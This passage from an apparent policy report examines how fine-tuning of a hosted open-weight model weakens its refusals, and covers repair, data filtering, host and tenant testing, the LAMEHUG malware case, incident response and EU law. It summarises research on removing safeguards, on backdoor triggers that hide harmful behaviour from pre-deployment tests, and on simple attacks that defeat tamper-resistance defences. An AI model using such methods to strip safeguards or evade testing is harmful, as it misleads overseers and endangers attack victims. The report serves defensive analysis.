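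Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave only partial protection. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on about 10,000 examples of refusals, and it then answered none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it answered 59.6 per cent of the harmful requests.

The effect varies a lot between studies. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. Training settings may explain part of the difference. Qi and colleagues found that larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals more. Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning used larger adjustments and smaller batches than Qi's standard runs on Llama 2, and went through the data five times instead of once. A host that sells fine-tuning can therefore reduce the risk by making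 smaller adjustments and larger batches the default.

The content of the examples is not enough to judge the danger. Wang and colleagues found that harmless examples can do much more damage if they teach the model to stop refusing. The coding firm might do this by accident if it trained K3 to answer legitimate security questions that K3 tends to decline.

These results come from small models, and K3 has about 350 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models are as fragile. The experiments also trained models to imitate written answers, whereas Fireworks presents its service mainly as a way to do reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and earns a score. If the firm gave points only for completed tasks, a refusal would earn nothing, so reinforcement learning could weaken refusals too.

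### How well repair works

Guo and colleagues found that refusals lost in fine-tuning were easy to restore. After a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten safety examples was enough that it again answered none of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, fifty safety examples were enough. Scores on general tests mostly held up, although one version lost about 11 points on a reading test.

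Repair may take this little effort because the model still detects harmful requests. Guo and colleagues traced the signals for refusing and complying through Llama's layers and found that the refusal signal was still there after fine-tuning, but the signal to comply had become stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing.

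Qi and colleagues got weaker results in 2023 when they mixed safety examples into the training data instead of adding them afterwards. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 500 safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave very harmful answers 19.7 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent without the safety examples and 5.5 per cent before any fine-tuning. Using 1,000 safety examples did not help further. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), additional training on harmless data only partly repaired a model that works with images. In one example, its misalignment score fell from 95 to 55.

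The studies used different models and tests, so they don't establish whether it is better to add safety examples during training or afterwards. Training on fifty examples of 500 tokens each, five times over, would use 125,000 tokens and cost about $9 at the rate for Fireworks's $65 run. The host would have to repeat the repair whenever the tenant trained the adapter again, and check that the model had not begun to refuse legitimate security questions.

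### What the developer can build in

Moonshot could try to make K3's safeguards survive customization, for example by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model has less to reveal if it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removing text about biology topics that could help someone make a weapon.

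The team's least compute-intensive filter rejected any document containing at least two listed terms. A more precise version passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it labelled harmless. The filtering used less than one per cent of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the team had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. That is also about 350 times as much text as Fireworks's $65 run used, so a tenant would be unlikely to undo such a safeguard by accident.

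However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found through a search tool. Moonshot would also have to filter the data before training, so it is too late to do this for K3. And filtering may not help with the harms that matter most for a coding assistant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and does not durably preserve simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. The paper leaves open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two draw on much of the same knowledge.

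Developers can also train a finished model to resist later changes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described its method as the first to withstand rigorous attacks of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it because it needed a lot of computation, and because later tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav got past several such defences without fine-tuning, raising the share of harmful requests that succeeded from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

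Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards harder. An imperfect defence could still help an honest tenant that briefly fine-tunes K3 on harmless data.

### What the host can check

Fireworks runs the training and serves the resulting model, so it can check the data beforehand and the model afterwards. Microsoft has done both for some of OpenAI's closed models. In 2025, its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covered GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft scanned customers' training data and stopped the job if it found too much harmful content. After training, it simulated conversations with the new model and blocked deployment if harmful answers were too common. Customers could not change the thresholds, and Microsoft stored only the final verdict.

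Microsoft's checks covered violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, but not malware or fraud. Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in both of those areas. A coding assistant could therefore have passed the checks even if fine-tuning had made it more likely to write ransomware.

Screening the training data takes few resources, but it mainly catches openly harmful examples and misses some of those. When Qi and colleagues gave 100 harmful answers to three moderation tools in 2023, the tools flagged between 17 and 27 of them, while GPT-4 flagged them all. Better models can fix that problem, but a content filter can't detect examples that weaken refusals if their content is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead proposes scoring each example by how much it degrades the model's safety. Both methods require the host to inspect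 the tenant's data, which may be confidential.

Testing the finished model is more direct because it measures refusals. Suppose a host uses 330 harmful prompts, as Qi and colleagues did, with 100 tokens per prompt and 1,000 per answer. At Fireworks's prices for K3.1 Pro, this would cost about $3.50 per adapter, plus a little more for another model to score the answers. That is a small addition to a $65 training run, and the host could use the same test for every tenant.

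A malicious tenant can train a model to behave well in tests but badly when a prompt contains a secret phrase. In a demonstration by Qi and colleagues, such a model gave very harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of test prompts without the phrase and 63.3 per cent with it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) also warns that the training data can look harmless. Tests before deployment are therefore best at catching honest mistakes, and the host still needs to filter live traffic to catch deliberate misuse.

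Hosts of open-weight models seem to leave most of the work of preserving safety training to tenants. Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models* directs customers to a separate guide on evaluating their models but doesn't require a safety test before deployment. The company's announcement of K3 adapters doesn't mention such a test either, although Fireworks may run checks that it doesn't advertise. Microsoft leaves safety tests to its Foundry customers, so those who upload a customized Kimi model can't count on the stricter checks that came with fine-tuning GPT-4o.

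Some companies rely on contracts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announced that anyone who signed up could fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on the company's training service. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also applies to modified versions of the models it covers, so customers who customize a model are still bound by the rules. But an honest customer can't learn from a contract that its model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

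### What the tenant can test

The coding firm knows what its assistant is for, so it can write better tests than a host that uses one set of prompts for every tenant. Its tests could include requests to attack a named company's network, along with legitimate security questions that the assistant should answer. The firm should use the same prompts and the same instructions to the model before and after fine-tuning, because Qi and colleagues found that the instructions affected the results even without fine-tuning.

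With 330 prompts, the firm would easily notice if the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 1 to 12 per cent (from about three answers to forty). It could not reliably detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, which is only about three more answers.

Models also vary their answers from one attempt to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with different random seeds and temperatures, settings that affect which words the model picks. The models were highly inconsistent about whether to refuse between 6.7 and 12 per cent of harmful prompts. If a model answers a harmful prompt one time in five, a single test has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem. Five independent tests reduce that chance to about 33 per cent.

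The firm should test the service its customers will use, since a deployment can differ from the trained model. Fireworks warns that when it has not approved a configuration for the exact version of the base model, it may silently substitute a default one. The service may then run without the adapter and behave like the base model, so any safety repair the firm had put in the adapter would be missing too.

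A small firm could run such tests in an afternoon if given the prompts and a scoring program. But a careless or malicious tenant may skip them, so it would be more reliable for the host to run a standard test automatically and let the tenant add its own.

### The same model on different hosts

A model's refusals can also change without any customization by tenants, because hosts choose how to run it. Hosts often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the weights less precise. Fireworks warns that the wrong compression method "can silently degrade quality". It could also make refusals less reliable, so a host should test them after compressing a model.

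Fireworks runs many base models in 8 or 4 bits by default, but a deployment that loads several adapters needs the 16-bit version. A tenant that moves from the ordinary service to its own adapters may therefore change the model's precision as well as its training. Fireworks also warns that the base version used for training may differ from the public weights on Hugging Face, so test results for the public version may not apply exactly.

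A host could also change the default instructions that accompany each request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) concludes that such instructions mostly affect how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If Fireworks told K3 to be more cautious, K3 would probably refuse both attackers and legitimate security testers more often.

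*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hosted open-weight models using data from late 2025. Services that sold the same model differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors, but differed less in price. The study did not measure refusals or confirm that every host ran identical weights, so its results show only that a model's name is a poor guide to the service a tenant will get.

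Moonshot could compare the hosts' safety directly and fairly cheaply. It could send the same harmful prompts, several times each, to its own copy of K3 and to all seven hosts that offered the model through OpenRouter on its release day. A host whose version refused much less often than Moonshot's could then look for a fault in its compression, settings or instructions. If Moonshot published the results, tenants could also consider safety when choosing a host.

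### Installing a safer version

In April 2025, OpenAI discovered that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and likely to encourage self-harm, so it restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have recalled those copies. Tse and colleagues likewise point out that corrections help only the people who choose to install them.

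Many tenants stay with old versions of a model. Li and colleagues found that customers were still using Qwen2.5-72B and older DeepSeek models after their successors had come out. They suggest that firms keep a model because they have already tested it and written prompts for it. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking a product, but it means that improvements in safety training may reach tenants slowly.

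On a shared endpoint, Fireworks could replace K3 with a corrected version for every tenant at once. This would help firms that never read security notices, but it could break some of their products if the new version formats code differently or refuses a request their software depends on. In its May 2026 guidance for Fireworks models sold by the token on Foundry, Microsoft gave customers 15 days' notice before retiring a model, which leaves a ten-person firm little time to test a replacement.

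Adapters make the update harder. If a tenant trained A and B to work with W, and the host replaces W with a new version, W′, the model computes W′x + BAx, a combination that nobody has tested. The combined model may do the tenant's task badly or lose some of the new version's refusals. Fireworks tells customers to use an adapter only with the exact base model it was trained on, so each tenant would have to train and test a new adapter. If a tenant has uploaded a complete set of customized weights, updating the shared model wouldn't change them.

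For an ordinary improvement, Fireworks could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and retrain tenants' adapters for them, if they let it reuse their data. A serious flaw would need a faster response, so Fireworks could block the dangerous requests with a filter the same day, before Moonshot finished a new version. A filter that reads only prompts and answers would also protect customized models, because it doesn't depend on their weights. A probe that reads K3's internal numbers might not work as well, because an adapter changes those numbers. Fireworks would have to retest the probe with each adapter.

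## Who responds when misuse is found

A filter can block a dangerous request, but people have to find out who else has sent the same one and warn the victim of an earlier attack. To do that, they first have to learn that something is wrong. In July 2025, when malware used a hosted open-weight model against the Ukrainian government, the first public sign was a batch of suspicious emails.

### The LAMEHUG case

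On 10 July, CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, received reports of emails impersonating ministry officials, according to The Hacker News. The attackers had sent the emails to government bodies from compromised accounts, with a malicious program attached. The program, LAMEHUG, gathered information about the victim's computer and copied documents to the attackers. In *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control.

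The LAMEHUG malware got some of its commands by sending written descriptions of them to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's service. It then ran whatever the model returned. It needed access tokens, which work like API keys, to use the service. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, put the number of tokens at about 270.

The tokens were probably stolen, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which would make their owners victims too. In 2023, the security company Lasso found 1,681 such tokens exposed in code repositories, as TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reported.

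Hugging Face may have passed the requests to Hyperbolic, another hosting company, rather than running the model itself. One of the service addresses that Simonovich lists includes Hyperbolic's name. If so, Hugging Face was the reseller and Hyperbolic the host, much like Microsoft and Fireworks in the K3 example. Hugging Face would have had the account records but not the machines that ran the model.

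A filter that checked one prompt at a time would probably have let these requests through. They asked for commands to collect information about a computer and copy its documents, which a system administrator might also want. The identical text coming from many tokens with different owners was more suspicious, but somebody would have had to compare requests across tokens to notice it.

CERT-UA made the case public on 17 July. In their analyses, CERT-UA, Cato and Google do not say whether Hugging Face cancelled the tokens, whether Hyperbolic blocked the requests or whether Alibaba did anything. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1220* names Hugging Face and Alibaba, but its only two reports come from CERT-UA and Cato. The companies may have acted without announcing it. Hugging Face knew how to cancel tokens, because it had done so and notified users after a break-in the year before, according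 to OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024).

It is also unclear how much the attackers stole. Simonovich thought they were mainly testing the technique, because the code was simple and they had made little effort to hide their use of AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group says it discovered APT28's malware in June, at least ten days before the reports reached CERT-UA. Its account, published in November, doesn't mention an earlier warning to Ukraine or Hugging Face. If Google gave no warning, the first company known to have spotted the malware had no part in stopping it.

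Google had an easier task with PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that used a key in its code to call Google's Gemini model. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware, then used what it had learned to improve its filters and the model. It could do all of this because it both developed and served Gemini. With LAMEHUG, the same work would have required Hugging Face, Alibaba and probably Hyperbolic to cooperate.

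### Who notices first

Customers often discover that a key has been stolen when they see their bills. In October 2026, intruders got into an old system at OpenCode, a popular open-source coding tool that stores users' keys for AI models. Users reported strange charges, including $400 overnight in one case and more than $1,700 in a day in another, according to FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026). OpenCode then acknowledged that the break-in had affected 1.4 per cent of its cloud console's users. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became involved in the clean-up, and some of the keys were cancelled.

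Those three companies mostly sell closed models, but a thief could use a K3 key in the same way. At $1,700 a day, the thief would run up charges of four times the coding firm's usual monthly bill before its staff arrived the next morning. Larger victims have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

Security companies have found other cases. SecurityWeek reported that Pillar Security uncovered a group hijacking AI services and reselling access to them. Most of the victims were running models on their own machines, where no hosting company could notice the misuse.

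Researchers at SentinelLABS, part of SentinelOne, a security company, searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, and found more than 6,000 different API keys in about 7,000 files (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, *LABScon25 Replay*). Most were harmless leaks, but some belonged to real malware (Paganini, 2025, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*). A key inside malware is a weakness for the attacker, because the malware loses access to the model once the provider cancels the key.

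Hosts find some attacks themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intruder who broke into its systems in 2026. But the intruder attacked the company's own systems, which it has strong reason to monitor.

Outsiders or paying customers first reported most of the model misuse in these cases, so a host needs a way for outsiders to contact it and staff who will read their messages. Hosts may catch more misuse than these cases show, because a host that quietly blocks an abuser has no reason to publish anything.

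### The steps of a response

The table divides a response to misuse of K3 into seven steps.

| Step | Who can take it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone, to any of the four companies | An outsider may not know which company serves the model |
| Triage (decide how serious and urgent it is) | The firm knows the user; Fireworks can look for similar traffic | Neither has the full picture |
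| Preserve evidence | The firm has conversations, Microsoft account records, Fireworks usage data | Fireworks stores no prompts by default |
| Block | The firm can close a login, Microsoft can cancel the key, Fireworks can stop the traffic | The last two also cut off innocent users |
| Notify | Microsoft can warn the firm; the firm can warn its customers and any victim it can identify | The victim may have no link to any of them |
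| Repair | Fireworks can add a filter the same day; Moonshot can train a safer model | Old copies of K3 stay in use |
| Review | All four companies | Nobody has a duty to bring them together |

When the tenant itself may be malicious, it matters whether the evidence is saved before the tenant is warned. If Microsoft warns a fraud ring first, the ring can delete its logs. Warning an honest firm early helps, because the firm has the best records.

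Developers are slow to repair their models, but Moonshot has shown that they can. It removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks before announcing the model in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Hosts still have to move their tenants to the new model to benefit.

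Strict filters can also hinder investigators. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that this happened when Hugging Face tried to analyse the 2026 break-in with commercial models. A host should arrange an exemption for its own investigators before an incident, when it has time to check who needs one.

### Evidence and zero retention

CERT-UA and Cato could read LAMEHUG's prompts because the malware contained them. Most misuse leaves less evidence. If someone uses the coding assistant to write ransomware, the finished program contains no API key and perhaps nothing to connect it with K3.

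Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* suggests that the AI services in cases such as LAMEHUG probably logged the requests and could have used the logs to investigate the attackers and cut off their access. Under Fireworks's zero-retention default, such a log might show heavy use of the firm's account on the night of an attack, but not that anyone had asked for ransomware.

The firm can fill this gap by keeping its own records of conversations, even for only 30 days. It would need to tell its customers and protect the records, since they would contain source code. If the firm also promised its customers zero retention, nobody would have the text.

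To catch malicious tenants, Fireworks could start storing an account's prompts after a serious alert, if its terms already allowed this. It wouldn't have the prompts sent before the alert, but an abuser who doesn't know about the alert will often continue. The privacy promise would be weaker only for accounts under suspicion.

### Suspending a tenant or a single user

A provider's quick response to misuse can hurt the victim of a theft. FintecDaily reported that a thief used up the quota on an OpenCode user's stolen key within hours, which triggered Google Cloud's anti-fraud controls, and that Google shut down the whole account that ran the user's live services. Cancelling the key would have stopped the thief and left the rest of the account running.

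The harm from a mistaken block depends on how many people it affects. Suppose the coding firm has 50 customers, each of whom loses $20 for every hour without the assistant. Fireworks gets an alert about one of them, and one in four such alerts is correct. Fireworks can impose a block now, which would last only until the firm had dealt with the customer, or it can leave the matter to the firm.

If Fireworks suspends the whole firm, innocent customers lose a combined $995 an hour on average (49 of them are affected if the alert is right, and all 50 if it is wrong). The suspension prevents harm only when the alert is right, so it is worthwhile only if a real abuser would do more than $3,980 of damage an hour. If Fireworks can block just the suspected customer, the average loss to innocent customers falls to $15 an hour, and the block is worthwhile if a real abuser would do more than $60 of damage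 an hour.

The figures are invented, but the gap between them would be large for any tenant with many customers. A host that can't tell end users apart must either tolerate much misuse or punish many innocent people. Scrambled user identifiers, which OpenAI already accepts, would let the host act against individual users instead.

Some cases still call for immediate suspension. Ransomware in a hospital could easily do more than $3,980 of damage an hour, and a tenant that exists only to commit fraud has no innocent customers to protect. Even then, Fireworks should tell a tenant that looks honest why it acted and give it a phone number to call. Otherwise, a ten-person firm that loses its service on a Friday night may have to wait until Monday to explain itself.

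### One report on K3, upstream and down

Suppose a customer's employee uses the coding assistant to write ransomware and attacks a clinic with it. Police later find the conversation on the employee's laptop, and the clinic's investigators learn about it. They see the coding assistant's name on the screen, but not the names K3, Fireworks or Microsoft.

The investigators write to the firm, which may have only a general support address. If somebody reads the message, the firm can save the conversation, disable the login and ask the customer about its employee. It should then tell Microsoft, because the same person may have accounts with other tenants. Microsoft can pass the case to Fireworks, which can search live traffic for similar requests and tell Moonshot how the employee got around K3's refusals.

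Warnings can also go the other way. If Moonshot discovers a new jailbreak, it can alert Fireworks, which can add a filter and ask Microsoft to warn tenants. The firm can then check its logs for customers who have already used the jailbreak. The table shows where this chain is weak.

| Link | Contract | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic and coding firm | None | Whatever address the firm publishes |
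| Coding firm and its customer | Yes | Yes |
| Coding firm and Microsoft | Yes, though Microsoft labels K3 a non-Microsoft product | Account email and support |
| Coding firm and Fireworks | No separate contract when the firm buys through Foundry | No assured route |
| Microsoft and Fireworks | Yes, but its terms on incidents are not public | Presumably yes |
| Fireworks and Moonshot | Moonshot's licence requires one above the revenue threshold; terms not public | Likely for a large host |
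| Coding firm and Moonshot | Only the public licence, if it applies at all | None assured |
| Clinic and Fireworks or Moonshot | None | Only public addresses, if the clinic knows whom to ask |

Every report from the firm to Moonshot must pass through two other companies. If each of the three senders takes one working day, Moonshot learns of the problem three working days after the firm does. Details may also be lost, because each company has a reason to remove its customers' confidential text. The firm could shorten the route by sending Fireworks a copy, and Microsoft could make this easier by listing a Fireworks abuse address on K3's catalogue page.

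### How well abuse notices work

The evidence about what happens after such a warning is better for web hosting than for AI. In late 2011, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore ran an experiment for *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012). They sent detailed notices about some websites that were spreading malware, notices with little detail about others, and none about the rest. After 16 days, 62 per cent of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45 per cent of those with no notice. Notices with little detail were about as ineffective as no notice.

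A host with zero retention has difficulty providing the detail needed to investigate misuse. If Fireworks tells the coding firm only that someone on its account broke the rules, the firm has almost no information to help it find the source among 50 customers. A user identifier and the time of each request would be far more useful, and neither requires Fireworks to store any text.

*Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), a much larger study by Li, Ho and colleagues from Google and universities, followed 760,935 incidents in which attackers had taken over legitimate websites. Contacting the site's owner directly raised the likelihood of a clean-up by more than 50 per cent and shortened infections by at least 62 per cent. This was not a randomized experiment, so some of the difference may exist because the owners Google could reach directly were more attentive anyway.

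Of the owners who asked Google to recheck their sites, 80 per cent had removed the visible problem by their first request. But attackers compromised more than 12 per cent of the sites again within 30 days, often because the owner hadn't fixed the original weakness. A firm that replaces a stolen key without finding out how it leaked runs the same risk.

These results apply best when a tenant's key has been stolen or an honest tenant has a malicious customer, because such tenants, like the owners of hijacked sites, usually want the problem to stop. A fraud ring would ignore the notice or learn from it. Notices can also work too slowly. In Vasek and Moore's experiment, 38 per cent of the sites that received detailed notices were still infected after 16 days, and a ransomware attack may be over in a day. The host should therefore send the notice and limit the suspicious traffic at the same time.

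Site owners also had a strong reason to respond because browsers were warning visitors away. When Google had no direct contact with an owner, sites with these warnings were cleaned up faster. A tenant whose customer attacks strangers may not feel such pressure unless the notice sets a deadline and makes suspension a real possibility.

### Sharing incidents between companies

Public databases record AI incidents too slowly to help stop them. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of hacking techniques that many security teams use, dates from 21 April 2026, nine months after CERT-UA's announcement. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor help researchers compare cases, and both rely heavily on what others have already published.

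Some companies have private arrangements for sharing information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in advanced AI. The members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to open-weight models, but not Fireworks, Together AI, Hugging Face, Moonshot or Alibaba. MITRE, a US non-profit, started a scheme in October 2024 for exchanging anonymized reports, with Microsoft among the participants. It mainly covered attacks on AI systems and failures in them, so a report of a customer using K3 to attack somebody else would not fit well.

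A host can respond quickly to a specific report without joining a scheme for sharing warnings. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found malicious models on Hugging Face, which disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That worked because all the models were on one platform. Someone misusing K3 can move among the seven or more hosts that offer it, and Lantern, through which companies exchange warnings, covers only child exploitation.

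A useful exchange for hosts could start with very little data. The 270 access tokens in LAMEHUG worked only at Hugging Face, so no other host needed to see them. But the malware's prompts could have helped any company serving the same Qwen model search its live traffic for LAMEHUG. The prompts came from the attackers' program, so CERT-UA could have sent them to every host without revealing any customer's text.

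## What the law assigns to each party

The clinic in the ransomware example has no contract with Moonshot, Microsoft, Fireworks or the coding firm, so it has to rely on the law to hold any of them responsible for the attack. The main statutes in the European Union, the United States and China impose duties on companies that develop models and companies that offer services to the public. Under most of these statutes, a host like Fireworks does not fit clearly into either group.

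### The developer's duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives most duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

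The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on these duties that a developer remains the provider when it uploads a model to another company's repository. Moonshot should therefore be K3's provider even for customers who use the model through Fireworks, and Moonshot's location in China makes no difference. However, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. A small firm could then have to document the training of a model it did not train, so it should check the licence for such an exclusion before selling in the EU.

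Open-source developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. K3 probably doesn't qualify for this exemption. The Commission rejects licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, and it counts a fee for use above a certain scale as payment for the model. Moonshot's requirement that hosts above a revenue threshold sign a separate agreement looks similar.

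The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training computation is commonly estimated at six calculations per active parameter per training token. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 may well exceed the threshold.

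In that case, Moonshot must test K3 for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release, and the Commission treats a developer's later versions as the same model if they build on the same large training run. But the Act doesn't require Fireworks to tell Moonshot about misuse, so Moonshot could have a duty to report incidents it never hears about.

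### When a tenant becomes a provider

A tenant that customizes a model can also become a provider. The European Commission treats it as one if the change significantly affects the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the customization used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

Hardly any tenant will reach that level. Fireworks's $65 training run on 860,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations by the same estimate. A third of 10²⁵ is about six million times as many, which would cost roughly $400 million at the same rate.

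However, the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can badly weaken refusals, so a tenant could damage K3's safeguards and stay far below the threshold. The Commission expects few companies to meet the threshold at present and may change it.

Responsibility for these smaller changes is unclear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm analysis, reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible even for changes it didn't make, unless the customer markets the modified model under its own name. On that reading, Moonshot would be responsible for adapters it has never seen. The Commission also notes that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an interface, control of the weights may help determine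 who modified it. For a K3 adapter, that could be Fireworks, which holds the weights, although the coding firm chose the data.

### Duties for the finished product

The firm is the "provider" of the coding assistant itself, which is an AI system, and the businesses that use it are "deployers". The firm must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The Act also requires a machine-readable mark on generated content, but official guidelines exempt source code, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A firm whose product generates pictures or ordinary text may rely on the model developer's built-in marking if it can show that the marking works.

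The duties are much heavier for "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants. The July 2026 amendment postponed these heavier duties until 2 December 2027 for such uses, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one can become its provider, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. If a customer adapted the coding assistant to rank job applicants, it could take over the firm's legal role as provider.

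The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its model or related services to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider will get. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A firm that used K3 for a hiring product would therefore need written terms from its suppliers, although a Foundry customer has no separate contract with Fireworks today.

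Microsoft's role as reseller is harder to classify under the Act, which gives duties to "distributors" of AI systems. Microsoft resells access to a model, and it is doubtful that a model alone counts as a system.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a provider if its system is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

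The second case comes close to a duty to monitor. The European Union lists refusal training, filters, abuse detection and a way for people to report problems among the possible safeguards. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a website, may also need to follow up reports of misuse. They must correct misuse they observe or hear about, and the remedy may depend on how they released the system, including whether it was open source.

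K3's coding assistant is an unlikely target, but another small tenant might sell a photo editor that uses an open-weight image model on a shared endpoint. That tenant would be the provider of the editor, so it couldn't leave safety entirely to the host. The host might not be a provider if it supplies only the model, although a public web page where people can try the model would look much more like a system of its own.

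The ban doesn't cover systems that produce the material only after "significant technical modification". That helps developers whose safeguards take a lot of work to remove, but it is unclear whether a $65 adapter counts as significant. The Commission's draft guidelines may settle such questions. The public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

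Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, defended the focus on companies by arguing that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here" (Euronews, 2026). National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Just after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). It is too early to judge the ban by that figure, but it will be hard to enforce against websites outside the EU.

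### Whether Fireworks is a hosting service

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, protects a "hosting" service from liability for its customers' illegal material if it doesn't know about the material, or acts quickly once it does. In return, the service must accept reports of illegal content, tell customers why it has restricted them and alert the authorities to suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Governments may not require it to monitor everything its customers do.

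The Act defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Hugging Face does this when people upload models. Fireworks does it when a tenant uploads an adapter or lets Fireworks keep conversations. But an ordinary K3 request under zero retention involves no lasting storage, and the model's answer isn't information the customer provided. Fireworks could therefore be a hosting service for only some of its products.

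If Fireworks is a hosting service, it couldn't easily suspend an EU tenant for illegal content without explaining why, even though its contract gives it the right to suspend. If it isn't, it loses hosting services' protection from liability and from a general duty to monitor. It could filter prompts voluntarily in either case.

Duties under the Act depend on a service's size, reach and risk (Lexology, *Online Safety Regulation*, 2026), so small companies are exempt from many of the extra rules for online platforms. In the best-known example involving generated images, authorities opened cases against X under the Act and EU privacy law after people used its Grok model to make sexualized images of women and girls (Seck and Maier, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, 2026). X was clearly covered because users also posted the images there, so these cases don't settle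 whether Fireworks is covered.

### Reporting and removal duties in the United States

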